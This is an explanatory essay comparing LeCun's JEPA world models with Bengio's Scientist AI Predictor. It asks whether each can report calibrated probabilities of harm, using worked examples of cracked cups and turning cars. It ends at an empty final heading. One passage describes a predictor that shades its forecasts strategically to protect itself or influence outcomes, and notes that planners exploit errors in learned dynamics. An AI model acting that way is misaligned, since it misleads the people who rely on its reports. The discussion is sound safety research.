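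LeCun's planner therefore uses normalized probabilities, which must be accurate. If R makes both branches equally likely when 95% of cars turn left, the average cost will be wrong. He writes that R would ideally represent the logarithm of a prior, and he suggests training a separate module to learn the distribution of z. The model itself is also uncertain. LeCun lists limited training data as one of seven sources of uncertainty, but sampling z only varies the future within one trained model, so it doesn't show how much another model that fits the same data would disagree.

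### Preventing collapse

A JEPA can reduce its prediction error to zero without learning anything. If both encoders output the same numbers for every input, the prediction is trivial and every pair has zero energy. Normalization prevented this collapse in the check reader. The latent variable z allows a second kind of collapse. If z has as many numbers as s_y, the predictor can ignore x and copy z, so some value of z makes the energy zero for every y. LeCun therefore wants z to be discrete, low-dimensional, sparse or noisy.

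Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun developed VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularization) to keep the encoders from collapsing. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Terver, Balestriero and colleagues, 2026) uses two of VICReg's penalties, computed over a batch of examples. The variance penalty applies when a feature's standard deviation across the batch falls below a target, usually 1. The covariance penalty is the average squared covariance between different features.

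If an encoder with two output features gives the same output for every example, both standard deviations are 0 and the variance penalty is about 1. If it copies one useful feature into both outputs, each with a variance of 1, the variance penalty is 0 but the covariance penalty is 1. Both penalties are zero only when the features vary enough and are uncorrelated.

Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed another method, SIGReg, in their 2025 paper on LeJEPA. It pushes the whole set of representations towards a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. Checking a cloud's shape in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so the program projects the batch onto random lines and tests whether the values on each line follow a standard bell curve. The penalty is the average departure from that curve. SIGReg has a single weight to tune, and Terver and colleagues found it less sensitive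 to its settings than VICReg. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, simple classifiers reached at best 91.0% accuracy with SIGReg representations and 90.1% with VICReg representations. Averaged over the settings tried, accuracy was 89.2% for SIGReg and 84.9% for VICReg. The worst VICReg setting scored 10%, which is no better than guessing.

Collapse also happens in world models. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) removed SIGReg from an earlier JEPA trained on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. A linear readout of the representation then recovered nothing about the block, whereas with SIGReg it explained 95% of the variance.

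SIGReg's bell curve describes how representations of many different situations should be spread out. It isn't a forecast, because it doesn't specify how likely each future is in a particular situation. A JEPA can satisfy it perfectly and still give no usable probability of an accident.

### Planning without probabilities

To plan with a JEPA, a program encodes the current view and a picture of the goal, then searches for actions whose predicted outcome is close to the goal's representation. In 2025 Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta did this with V-JEPA 2, whose encoder had learned from more than a million hours of internet video. They froze the encoder and trained an action-conditioned predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. Robot arms in two laboratories could then pick up and place objects by planning towards goal images.

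Terver and colleagues tested a much smaller model in a simulated world of two rooms, where the wall's position changes and an agent may have to move away from the goal before reaching it. The planner tries 200 action sequences at a time, adds up each sequence's predicted distances from the goal over up to 90 steps, and gives more weight to sequences with lower totals. The agent reached its goal in 97% of trials. The success rate fell to 47% without the variance penalty and to 46% without the covariance penalty.

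Removing another training term, which requires the model to work out the action from two successive representations, reduced success to 1%. Terver and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations. For example, a wall that stays in place throughout an episode is very easy to predict and differs between episodes, so a representation that describes the wall and omits the agent could avoid collapse without containing the right information.

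The planner computes its weights with the Gibbs formula but uses them only to guide the search. A weight of 0.9 does not imply any particular chance that a sequence will succeed, and changing the temperature would change the weight but not that chance.

Fu and colleagues built LeWAM, a model with about 17 million parameters that trains the encoder, the predictor and a policy that proposes actions together. The planner samples action sequences from the policy, improves them by gradient descent on the predicted distance to the goal, and keeps the best one. Over ten simulated tasks, LeWAM succeeded 93.5% of the time, against 50.9% for the earlier JEPA with a standard search. On a task that required robots to transport an object, the figures were 83.3% and 2.8%. When goals were 100 steps ahead instead of 25, success fell to an average of 46.2% over four tasks for LeWAM and 10.9% for the earlier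 model.

Part of LeWAM's advantage comes from modelling a distribution. Its policy learns the range of actions that people or programs took in each situation, and this improved planning more than predicting the average action and adding noise did. The average of two good actions can be a bad one, as at the fork. The high planning scores come only from simulation. On physical robots, Fu and colleagues ran the policy without planning, and it succeeded in 33% of 90 trials, against 39% and 29% for two established methods.

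A planner that searches for the lowest energy can also choose a bad plan because the model wrongly gives it a low energy. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes a different model, built at NVIDIA, that is also called LeWAM. The paper reports that a planner free to choose any raw actions can exploit inaccuracies in the predicted dynamics. The NVIDIA planner did better when it searched only through actions that the learned policy could generate.

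None of these success rates measures calibration. The two-room agent succeeds 97% of the time, but its model doesn't output a probability of success before a trial, so there is no prediction to compare with the result. A planner could also do well on average without providing any signal of which trials will fail. To test whether the final energy provides that signal, researchers would need to check whether failures were more common when it was high. Converting the energy into a probability of failure would take a further step.

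### The reply from generative models

An obvious objection to LeCun is that generative models already handle high-dimensional data. Autoregressive models write long texts and can produce video piece by piece, while diffusion models, which turn noise into images in small steps, produce detailed pictures and video. Some robot controllers now build on generative models. Fu and colleagues cite DreamZero, a 2026 system that predicts future video and actions together and is based on a pretrained video generator.

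In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika, LeCun argues that a distribution over all possible video frames is mathematically intractable. He grants that prediction works for text, because the number of possible words is finite. But he says that cutting video into squares and treating them like words "doesn't work that well", because too many details of the future are not in the input. He proposes leaving out such details, as scientists do when they use the ideal gas law to predict pressure from temperature and volume without using the position of every molecule. He describes diffusion models as an interesting version of the denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to repair corrupted data, and he classes that kind of training as contrastive.

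The claim of intractability is too strong if it means that no normalized model of video can exist, since an autoregressive model over video tokens is normalized. LeCun is more convincing when he says that such a distribution isn't useful. Suppose a clip has 10,000 patches of texture, each with one bit of randomness, and a car whose indicator shows which way it will turn. A model that uses the indicator has an expected log loss of 10,000 bits. One that ignores it has a loss of 10,001 bits, which is 0.01% worse. Training for likelihood therefore does very little to teach the second model what the indicator means, even though a driver needs to know that.

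This is a good argument for leaving out the texture, but without the texture the car has only two possible turns, and normalizing over two outcomes is easy. The Gibbs formula can also normalize the usual JEPA energy, which is a squared distance. If there is no latent variable and the representation consists of d numbers that can each take any value, the partition function is (π/β)^(d/2) for every x. The distribution is then a bell curve around the prediction, with a width that depends only on β. The model's uncertainty about the next second would therefore be the same on an empty road as in heavy traffic, unless it were also trained to predict the width.

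## Does predicting in an abstract space hide what a model cannot predict?

Training a JEPA changes both the prediction and its target, so the error can fall because the predictor forecasts better or because the encoder stops recording whatever is hard to forecast. The penalties that prevent collapse rule out a constant representation, but a representation can vary a great deal and still omit something important.

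Suppose an encoder has room for one number about a car approaching a junction. It could record which way the car turns, which nobody can predict from the earlier frames, or the car's speed a second later, which is easy to predict. If both have a variance of 1, the best prediction of the turn has an average squared error of 1, while the best prediction of the speed might have an average squared error of 0.05. Both choices satisfy the variance penalty, so training favours recording the speed because its error is lower. Leaving out the turn is dangerous if a cyclist is on one of the roads the car could take, though it is harmless if both are empty.

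### Two futures and a cracked cup

Now suppose the encoder does record the turn, as +1 for right and −1 for left, and the two are equally likely. As at the fork, a predictor without a latent variable does best by outputting the average, 0, which matches neither turn. The energy is then 1 for either turn and 0 for a state that never occurs. An average squared error of 1 could also come from a single cluster of outcomes centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so neither the prediction nor its average error shows that there are two possible futures. LeCun's latent variable z would allow a prediction for each turn, but the values of z would need probabilities too.

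The second case is worse because the prediction error doesn't reveal the problem. For example, a robot sets cups down on a table, and 10% of them are cracked and break on contact. The encoder records each cup's position but not whether it is cracked or broken. If the predictor always gets the position right, the prediction error is zero whether or not the cup breaks, so the model looks certain. No choice of β in the Gibbs formula can recover the 10% breakage rate, because both outcomes have the same energy.

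An engineer could train a separate classifier to estimate the risk of breakage from the representation. The best it could do is to give every cup a 10% risk, which is calibrated but doesn't pick out the cracked ones. A classifier working from the camera image could give risks close to 0 or 1. In general, for an input x, its representation s and a planned action a,

P(harm | s, a) = the average of P(harm | x, a) over all inputs x that have the representation s

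For every input, the probability of harm given the representation equals the probability given the full observation only if the representation keeps all the information relevant to harm. Statisticians call such a representation sufficient.

*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026), which recasts JEPA as a probabilistic model, proves a related result for planning. If the future costs of any sequence of actions depend on the past only through the representation, then some optimal policy needs only the representation, and the model doesn't have to reconstruct pixels. One route to this result assumes that the costs can be computed from the representation. The cup example violates that assumption because breakage is not a function of position, even though each position perfectly predicts the later ones. Huang also states that training alone does not guarantee a sufficient representation. One has to exist, the networks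 have to be able to express it, and training has to come close to the global optimum over a rich enough set of time horizons.

### The bell curve behind squared error

The Gibbs formula turns a squared-distance energy into a Gaussian centered on the prediction, with a width that depends only on β. If the variance in each direction is σ², then β = 1/(2σ²), and the negative log density is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Minimizing the squared error is therefore the same as maximizing the likelihood with σ fixed.

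For the two turns, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it gives a 38% probability to states within 0.5 of the midpoint, where the true probability is zero. For the cups, the error is always zero, so the likelihood keeps rising as σ shrinks, and only a minimum set on σ limits how confident the fitted model becomes.

### Is the missing detail irrelevant?

LeCun defends predicting in an abstract space by arguing that most of what a model can't predict, such as the movement of leaves, is irrelevant to what anyone needs to know. Huang tested a version of this claim with a "noisy TV" experiment, named after a thought experiment in which a novelty-seeking agent gets stuck watching television static.

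Each observation consists of 20 numbers that mix a four-number signal with a four-number distractor and a little sensor noise. The signal rotates steadily, with a small random disturbance. The distractor keeps 90% of its value at each step, plus fresh noise, and Huang multiplied the distractor by a factor from 0 to 8. All the models were linear and had to compress the observation into four numbers, enough for the signal or the distractor but not both. After training them on 6,000 time steps, Huang used linear regression to recover the signal and the distractor from each model's four numbers. The table shows the share of variance recovered on 2,000 new steps.

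| Model | Signal, scale 4 | Distractor, scale 4 | Signal, scale 8 | Distractor, scale 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, which reconstructs the current observation | 73% | 46% | 50% | 62% |
| Predictor of the next observation | 76% | 34% | 58% | 45% |
| JEPA | 100% | 0% | 93% | 18% |
| VJEPA | 99% | 0% | 87% | 25% |
| Bayesian JEPA | 90% | 16% | 84% | 24% |

The three joint-embedding models were clearly better at keeping the signal, but the signal was also much easier to predict. About 19% of the distractor's variance is new at each step, compared with almost none of the signal's. The experiment therefore shows that a JEPA keeps the more predictable part of its input, which Huang had decided in advance was the relevant part. If harm depended on the distractor, the ranking would reverse, because at scale 4 the regression recovered 46% of the distractor's variance from the autoencoder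 and none from the JEPA. The models were also limited to four numbers, and a model with eight could have kept both the signal and the distractor.

Huang's proof that a JEPA can safely ignore nuisance detail has the same weakness. It defines a nuisance as anything that adds no information about the future target representation. That representation is learned, so if the target encoder leaves out breakage, a crack counts as a nuisance.

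### Predicting a distribution over representations

VJEPA (variational JEPA) predicts a distribution over future representations instead of a single representation. In Huang's implementation, the predictor outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the future representation. The target encoder does the same, and the program draws a sample from its distribution. The loss is the negative log density of that sample under the predicted distribution, plus a penalty that keeps the target encoder's distribution close to a standard normal distribution.

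The predicted width can now be larger in heavy traffic than on an empty road. Huang shows that the width makes no difference to a one-step plan if the cost is quadratic and the variance is the same for every action, but otherwise it can change the decision. Suppose the cost is the squared distance from the centre of a lane. A fast manoeuvre ends at the centre on average, with a variance of 4, and a slow one ends 1 unit away on average, with a variance of 0.25. A planner that uses only the average positions calculates costs of 0 and 1, so it chooses the fast manoeuvre. The expected costs, which include the variance, are 4 and 1.25, so the slow one is better.

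However, the predicted variance may not be right, because it combines the real unpredictability of the future with the spread that the target encoder adds. If the encoded position has a variance of 0.1 and the target encoder adds 0.5, a well-trained predictor outputs 0.6. Huang found that the variances become uncalibrated when the penalty is too weak and that the representation collapses when the penalty is too strong. The noisy TV experiment measured only how well the signal could be recovered, so it doesn't show whether, for example, nine in ten outcomes fall inside the predicted 90% intervals.

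A single Gaussian still averages the two turns, as Huang acknowledges. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) proposes a mixture of Gaussians instead, building on an older kind of network for problems with several valid answers. A mixture could put half its probability near +1 and half near −1, which would solve the first case.

It would not solve the second problem. Even a perfect distribution over the cup's position gives no probability of breakage, because no region of the representation space corresponds to a broken cup. A predicted variance also does not separate chance from ignorance. Engineers often estimate ignorance with an ensemble, a set of separately trained models whose predictions differ where the data leave the answer uncertain. Huang presents VJEPA as an alternative that needs less computation, but it has only one set of weights, so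 there are no separate predictions to compare.

How a planner uses the distribution also matters. Huang's sampling algorithm draws one future for each candidate sequence of actions and picks the sequence whose future scores best. A sequence with a 10% chance of a collision will show no collision in 90% of draws, so the algorithm favours sequences that got a lucky draw. Drawing many futures for each sequence would reduce this problem.

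Bayesian JEPA, or BJEPA, multiplies the predicted distribution by a second one, which describes a goal or a constraint η:

p(s_y | s_x, η) ∝ p_dynamics(s_y | s_x) · p_prior(s_y | η)

Multiplying two Gaussians and normalising the result gives another Gaussian, centred on a weighted average of their means. Suppose a dynamics model predicts that a car will stop after 10 metres, and the goal is for it to stop after 6 metres, each with a variance of 1. The combined distribution has a mean of 8 metres and a variance of 0.5. Including the goal shifts the "prediction" by two metres and makes it look more certain, although the goal provides no new evidence about the brakes.

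This is reasonable when searching for plans, but the result would be misleading as a forecast. Suppose the dynamics give a 10% chance of entering an unsafe region, and the prior gives that region no weight. The product then sums to 0.9, and dividing by 0.9 gives a distribution with zero chance of entering the region. The normalizing constant is the probability of staying safe, but Huang's gradient-based planner doesn't need to compute it. A safety check would have to use the dynamics model alone, which BJEPA keeps as a separate part.

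### Reading density from the encoder

In *Gaussian Embeddings*, Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) argue that JEPAs learn a probability density without being designed to. They reason that training pushes the representations toward a Gaussian distribution, which requires the encoder to stretch regions where data are dense and squeeze regions where they are sparse.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose 90% of inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, the other 10% lie evenly between 1 and 2, and the encoder has to spread its outputs evenly from 0 to 1. It must map the first interval onto 0 to 0.9 and the second onto 0.9 to 1. Its slopes are then 0.9 and 0.1, which are exactly the two densities. With many dimensions, a suitably scaled bell-shaped cloud lies almost evenly over the surface of a sphere, and the stretching factor is the product of the singular values σ_k of the Jacobian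 J_f(x), the matrix of the encoder's slopes at x. The authors call its logarithm the JEPA-SCORE:

JEPA-SCORE(x) = Σ ln σ_k(J_f(x))

On artificial data, the score's correlation with the true log density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the number of dimensions and samples. With pretrained image encoders, galaxy images, which were not in the training data, scored much lower than ordinary photographs. *LeCellModel* (2026) uses the same score as a proxy for density in data on gene activity in single cells. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) notes that the singular values take too much computation for procedures that need them at every step.

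The score measures how common an input is, up to an unknown constant factor, not the probability of what happens next. A low score is not a sign of danger either. In the bird classes that Balestriero and colleagues examined, flying birds scored high and sitting birds scored low. Because the score is a density, it also depends on the coordinates that describe the input.

Their proof also leaves the density undetermined among inputs that share a representation. If cracked and whole cups have the same representation, the encoder's slopes can be too high for one group and too low for the other without changing the overall cloud. The score therefore isn't a reliable measure of how common a detail is once the encoder has dropped it, though it may still help a system refuse unfamiliar inputs.

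### Surprise as a test of physics

Developmental psychologists test what infants know about objects by showing them impossible events and measuring how long they look. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapted this test to V-JEPA, a JEPA for video. Each possible video was paired with a matched impossible one, in which, for example, a ball might roll behind a screen and never reappear. V-JEPA predicts the representation of the coming frames, and the distance between the predicted and actual representations is the "surprise". V-JEPA gets a pair right if the impossible video has the higher surprise.

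V-JEPA was right on 98% of pairs in the IntPhys benchmark and on 66% and 62% in two others. Guessing would give 50% on each. A model that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks, though newer models have since overtaken both language models. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that predicting representations can capture regularities that pixel prediction misses.

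V-JEPA did well on object permanence but was close to chance on solidity and collisions, which are especially relevant to physical harm. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, and that the model's low frame rate may also contribute. They chose the context length that gave the best result for each property and model, so the figures show best-case performance.

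It is also unclear how much physics the test measures. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod argue in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* that a violation such as a teleporting object also departs from the low-level statistics of natural video. A model could react to the unusual pixels without having learned anything about objects. *Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data* reports that leading models still fall short of people on intuitive-physics benchmarks, although V-JEPA equalled or beat human volunteers on IntPhys.

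Comparing two matched videos requires only ranking their energies, but flagging an event in a single video would require a threshold that works across scenes, and the flag would come only after the event had begun. Surprise can also mislead when more than one future is possible. V-JEPA's training minimizes absolute error, for which the best single prediction is the median. If 60% of cars turn right (+1) and 40% turn left (−1), the prediction is +1. An ordinary left turn then has a surprise of 2, while driving straight into the divider (0) has a surprise of only 1. If the representation records only position, a cup that breaks where the model predicted it would be produces no surprise.

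### When does a JEPA keep everything?

Two theorems from 2026 give conditions under which a JEPA loses nothing. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) that LeJEPA, which uses the SIGReg penalty, can recover a world's hidden variables up to a linear transformation. Their result covers a broad class of worlds whose variables change by a stationary process with additive noise.

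*MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) extends this kind of result to worlds with actions. It assumes that the state follows a standard Gaussian distribution, that each action changes the state linearly with Gaussian noise, and that the representation has as many dimensions as the state. Every encoder that reaches the minimum squared error then reproduces the state exactly, apart from a rotation or reflection. With that encoder fixed, fresh data are enough to estimate the full distribution of the next state for each action. Under these assumptions, training on squared error is a sound basis for probabilities, but estimating them takes a separate step.

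One of the theorem's conditions concerns details that are hard to predict. In a world with a single action and two independent variables, whose correlations from one step to the next are b₁ and b₂, with b₁ the larger, the condition reduces to b₂² > b₁⁴. If b₁ = 0.9 and b₂ = 0.5, it fails, since 0.25 is less than 0.66. An encoder that records the second variable has a prediction error of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 on it. If it records a rescaled square of the first variable instead, the error is 1 − 0.66 = 0.34. The square of a bell-shaped variable is uncorrelated with the variable itself, so this representation satisfies both the variance and the covariance penalties. The best encoder by this measure therefore records the first variable in two forms and omits the second.

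SIGReg would rule out this trick, because the square of a bell-shaped variable is not bell-shaped. But SIGReg would not help if the representation could hold only one number, since the encoder would still record the more predictable variable.

Many real states are not Gaussian. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) considers a robot arm with two joints, whose angles return to the same place after a full turn. It shows that the Gaussian's special status does not carry over to all such spaces, and concludes that the target for the representations should match the geometry of the hidden variables. The Gaussian theorems also do not cover discrete states, such as whether a cup is whole or broken.

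The theorems describe the best possible solution, which training may not reach. *LeJEPA* (2025) describes existing JEPA training as brittle and proposes SIGReg as part of the fix. SIGReg still needs a suitable weight, because a weak penalty lets the encoder lower its error by recording less. When Terver and colleagues reduced the weight from 10 to 0.1, the accuracy of simple classifiers on small photographs fell from 90.9% to 27.2%.

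### What pixel and token predictors keep

Training can't change the target of a model that predicts pixels or tokens, so failing to predict a crack raises the model's loss, though perhaps only slightly. Proper scoring rules rely on this because they reward honest probabilities for outcomes that the forecaster didn't choose. When a JEPA is trained with a logarithmic score on its own representations, training also changes the targets, so the score can improve because the representations leave out details that are hard to predict. Researchers can compare two pixel models by their losses on the same video, but they can't compare two JEPAs this way because the losses refer to different targets.

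Predicting the fixed target uses up some of the model's capacity. Huang shows that the loss for predicting observations includes a term for irrelevant detail, so a small model that ignores this detail has a higher loss. This applies to irrelevant detail that is predictable, such as a scrolling advertisement, but not to true static, because storing its past values doesn't help predict it.

A fixed target doesn't guarantee that a model keeps the right details either. In the noisy TV experiment, the autoencoder lost half of the signal at scale 8. A small crack in a cup, like the car's indicator among 10,000 patches of texture, contributes little to the loss, so a pixel model may miss it too. But people can count how often cups break in the futures a pixel model generates. Models that predict video tokens fall between pixel models and models that predict in an abstract space, because compressing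 each frame into tokens can also lose fine detail.

Designers can instead train a representation to predict the outcomes they care about. Kaplowitz and colleagues' system for teams of agents in the game StarCraft predicts rewards and whether play continues, as well as future representations. For the robot, designers would add breakage to the outcomes it predicts.

Engineers can test whether a representation has lost something relevant by training one classifier of harm on the representation and another on the original observations, then comparing their logarithmic scores on new cases. For the cups, the first classifier would have an average penalty of 0.33 and the second could come close to 0. The gap estimates how much information about breakage the encoder has discarded. The test needs labelled examples of the harm in question, so it can't reveal omissions that nobody thought to look for.

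## What does Bengio want a predictor to report, and why?

Bengio wants a predictor to report the probability that a statement, such as "this cup will break", is true given a prior and a fixed set of data. Training can't change this target, whereas it can lower a JEPA's error by changing what the model has to predict. Bengio and colleagues call the system that approximates these probabilities the Scientist AI Predictor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that making an AI honest "only requires changing the training objective and the way the data is processed". He wants these probabilities because theories that fit the data equally well can differ on whether an action is safe.

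### Two theories about a cup

Suppose a robot has picked up 500 cups without breaking one, always with a grip of less than 20 newtons. One theory is that the cups can withstand any force the robot can apply, and another is that they crack above 25 newtons. Both fit the 500 successes equally well. But a proposed grip of 30 newtons has a 0.1% chance of breaking a cup under the first theory and a 90% chance under the second.

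Ordinary training produces one set of weights that fits the data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original Scientist AI proposal, points out that the usual training objectives don't reward a network for spreading probability over several explanations. The network might therefore output 0.1% or 90%, depending on accidents such as its random starting weights. An output of 0.1% would look the same as one based on thousands of tests at 30 newtons.

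A Bayesian predictor averages over the theories instead, weighting each by its posterior probability:

P(break | action, data) = Σ P(break | action, theory) · P(theory | data)

If the two theories start with equal weight, the estimated risk is 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 90%, or about 45%, and an owner who tolerates a 1% risk would reject the grip. Most of this uncertainty is epistemic. If someone tests the grip on a spare cup and the cup survives, the estimate falls to 8%, and after three survivals it is 0.2%.

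More data of the same kind may not help. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio notes that several causal models can still fit the data even with unlimited observations. If the robot always grips heavy cups harder, and heavy cups break more often, you can't tell from its records whether the weight or the grip breaks them. Someone deciding whether to grip a light cup hard needs to know which it is.

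This is an argument against relying on one explanation, so it applies to a normalized model with a single set of weights as much as to a JEPA. But probabilities can be averaged across models because they share a common unit, which the energies of separately trained models don't.

### Claims and observations

Bengio wants a predictor to report the probability that an answer is true, and calibration alone does not guarantee this. Suppose 80 out of 100 texts on some question give the same wrong answer. A language model that assigns this answer 80% is calibrated about what people write, but 80% is not the probability that the answer is true.

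The first change is therefore to the data. Before training, a program rewrites every source as statements that are either true or false, and marks each one as a direct observation or as a claim that someone made. Bengio and colleagues call this step epistemic contextualization, and Bengio calls it a "truthification pipeline" in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. Only measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements count as observations. Almost everything else becomes a record of what a source said and when. For example, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, so it becomes "Yoshua uttered Hello!", which can be true or false. The claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would appear only as the fact that the Flat Earth Society's website stated it in 2025.

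The Predictor treats the truth of the claim itself as unknown and estimates its probability. Suppose the claim that the cups can withstand 40 newtons has a prior probability of 50%, and a laboratory reports it. If the laboratory would publish this 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the report raises the probability to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. The same report from a second, independent laboratory with the same publication rates raises it to 90%. A website that copies the first report doesn't change the probability, and neither does a manufacturer that would make the claim whether or not it was true. The records include the source and date so that the Predictor can learn these differences between sources.

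Outside mathematics and science, nearly all the data may be claims, which would leave the Predictor little practice with plain facts. To address this, training must include "x is true" among the possible explanations whenever a record shows that someone asserted x. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to prevail as explanations because one fact, such as a chemical's toxicity, can account for many separate reports. They call this an assumption and suggest testing it by inspecting the explanations the system generates and checking whether its answers about a fact are consistent with its answers about what people have claimed.

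The paper promises less for moral claims. The data can record that a person called torture wrong, but the paper does not guarantee that the Predictor will converge to the moral truth.

The rewriting program can also cause errors by marking the wrong statement as an observation. Conditioning on a statement gives it a posterior probability of one, so if the program records a faulty gauge's reading as the actual force, no later evidence can lower that probability. It would be safer to record "The gauge displayed 18 newtons". Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting will sometimes introduce errors, and recommend data checks and more frequent refusals to answer where errors matter.

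### The posterior as the target

The Predictor takes a context x and a statement y and returns one number, Q(y|x). This is its estimate of

Pₙ(y|x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is the rewritten dataset of n records. The prior covers causal models, which are programs that specify how each variable depends on others and on chance. Shorter programs get more weight. In the 2025 proposal, each additional bit of description halves a theory's prior probability, so if the second theory about the cups takes three more bits to state than the first, it starts with one-eighth of the weight, and the estimated risk is 10% instead of 45%.

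The Gibbs formula with β = 1 yields exactly the posterior over theories if the energy of a theory is −ln(prior × likelihood), where the likelihood is the probability of the data under the theory. Bayes' rule fixes the scale of these energies, so nobody has to choose it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed training networks on such energies, with one component to generate theories and another to answer questions by averaging over them. In the 2026 version, a second network, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements for the Predictor to average over.

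The second change is to the training objective J, which must satisfy

J(Q) = 0 if Q = Pₙ, and J(Q) > 0 otherwise

If the posterior probability of breakage is 10%, the objective J must penalize an answer of 8% or 12%. The average squared difference between Q and Pₙ over all questions would do this, but computing it requires already knowing Pₙ. A usable objective has to detect errors indirectly, for example by penalizing answers that conflict with each other. A predictor that gives "the cup breaks" 10% and "the cup breaks and the second theory is true" 15% must be wrong about at least one of them. Consistency isn't enough, though, because a predictor can be consistent and still start from the wrong prior. Bengio and colleagues state the property that J must have but leave J's exact formula open.

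### An honest answer can be wrong

Honesty in this sense combines calibration, fairness and the absence of strategy, and it depends on how the predictor arrives at its answer. The 2025 proposal mentions a football pundit who makes underconfident predictions to protect his reputation. If he believes a team has an 80% chance of winning and says 60%, he is being strategic, even if 60% turns out to be the better estimate.

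An honest predictor can still underestimate the risk. Suppose the second theory about the cups takes seven more bits to state than the first. Its weight is then 1/129, and the estimated risk of a 30-newton grip is 0.8%. If the second theory is true, nine cups in ten will break, even though the owner followed a 1% limit and the Predictor reported the posterior exactly. An exact posterior is calibrated on average over worlds drawn from its prior, but it may not be calibrated in the one world where the robot works. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior can be mistaken if the prior is bad, the data are insufficient or the model class is wrong, and that limited computation adds errors.

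To keep the Predictor from choosing its answers strategically, they prohibit any training signal that rewards it for the effects of releasing those answers. For example, engineers may not choose between two versions of the network based on what happened after each was deployed. The Predictor can still forecast those effects, and sometimes must. Suppose publishing a forecast below 50% for a bank run would reassure depositors, making the chance of a run 10%, while publishing a higher forecast would alarm them, making it 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would then both be accurate once published. In such cases, ordinary code outside the Predictor chooses between the forecasts using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lower risk of harm.

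### Epistemic caution

Bengio and colleagues are particularly concerned about confident errors, and define epistemic caution to measure them. For a level ρ between 0 and 1, a predictor fails on a question if either

- Q > 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ < 1 − ρ, or
- Q < ρ/2 while Pₙ > ρ.

At ρ = 0.1, the first kind of failure is an answer above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, and the second is an answer below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. Here are some estimates of the risk from an action:

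| Predictor's answer, Q | Posterior, Pₙ | Failure at ρ = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 85% | Yes |
| 97% | 92% | No |
| 3% | 12% | Yes |
| 6% | 60% | No |
| 0.4% | 9% | No |

The fourth answer is badly wrong, but 6% does not count as confident at this level. The fifth would be a serious error for an owner with a 1% limit, who needs ρ = 0.01. At ρ = 0.01, the owner can allow an action only if Q is below 0.5%, and then the posterior risk exceeds 1% only when the predictor has failed.

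The predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every value of ρ, the share of questions it fails on shrinks to zero as training continues. To prove that this happens, the paper assumes that errors of any given size become vanishingly rare with enough training. A failure at ρ = 0.1, for example, requires Q to differ from the posterior by more than 5 percentage points, so such failures must become vanishingly rare too.

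The result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption. It also concerns the share of questions on which a system fails, and even a small share can mean many failures. At one failure per million, a system that answers ten million questions a day fails about ten times a day. Failure is also measured against the posterior. In the seven-bit example, Q and Pₙ are both 0.8%, so there is no failure at any level, even though the true risk is 90%.

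### Can a network get close to the posterior?

Exact Bayesian inference, like computing Z exactly, is usually impossible because it requires summing over too many combinations. The 2025 proposal gives the example of rain and wet grass. Estimating how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained is easy, but estimating how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet requires considering snow, sprinklers and everything else the question leaves out. Just 30 unmentioned yes-or-no facts have about a billion combinations.

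Bengio and colleagues respond that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computation. Before that limit, they say, users should add safety margins and withhold answers when the uncertainty is large. If Q is within 0.3 percentage points of the posterior, a 1% limit on the posterior becomes a 0.7% limit on Q. This is sensible, but setting the margin requires knowing the size of the error, and they leave measuring it to future work.

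Bengio distinguishes between including false theories, getting the weights of known theories slightly wrong, and missing a plausible theory altogether. A false theory that predicts harm only makes the system too cautious, and small errors in the weights can be estimated from training errors. Missing a theory is the serious danger and is especially hard to measure, because a network that gives a theory almost no probability will almost never generate it, and so gets no signal that anything is wrong. In the cup example, a network that never found the second theory would report a risk of 0.1%. A confidence interval based on its errors about the first theory could be very narrow and still exclude the correct answer.

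*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares this to searching for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. The paper suggests giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, so that it at least doesn't overlook dangers people already know about. The paper concedes that this does not guarantee finding better theories.

Limited computation can also bias the weights. According to the 2025 proposal, a network may underestimate how well a theory fits the data if the theory's predictions take a lot of computation. This is often useful, as when a chemist uses approximations instead of quantum mechanics for a large molecule. But if the theory that predicts harm is the one that takes a lot of computation, the same effect lowers the reported risk.

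The 2025 paper argues that more computation will keep bringing a network closer to the right probabilities without more real-world data, because the network can train on examples the system generates itself. This is true if the posterior is the objective's only minimum and training reaches that minimum. Neither paper shows that training will reach it for a large network, or how much computation that would take.

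### What if the prior is wrong?

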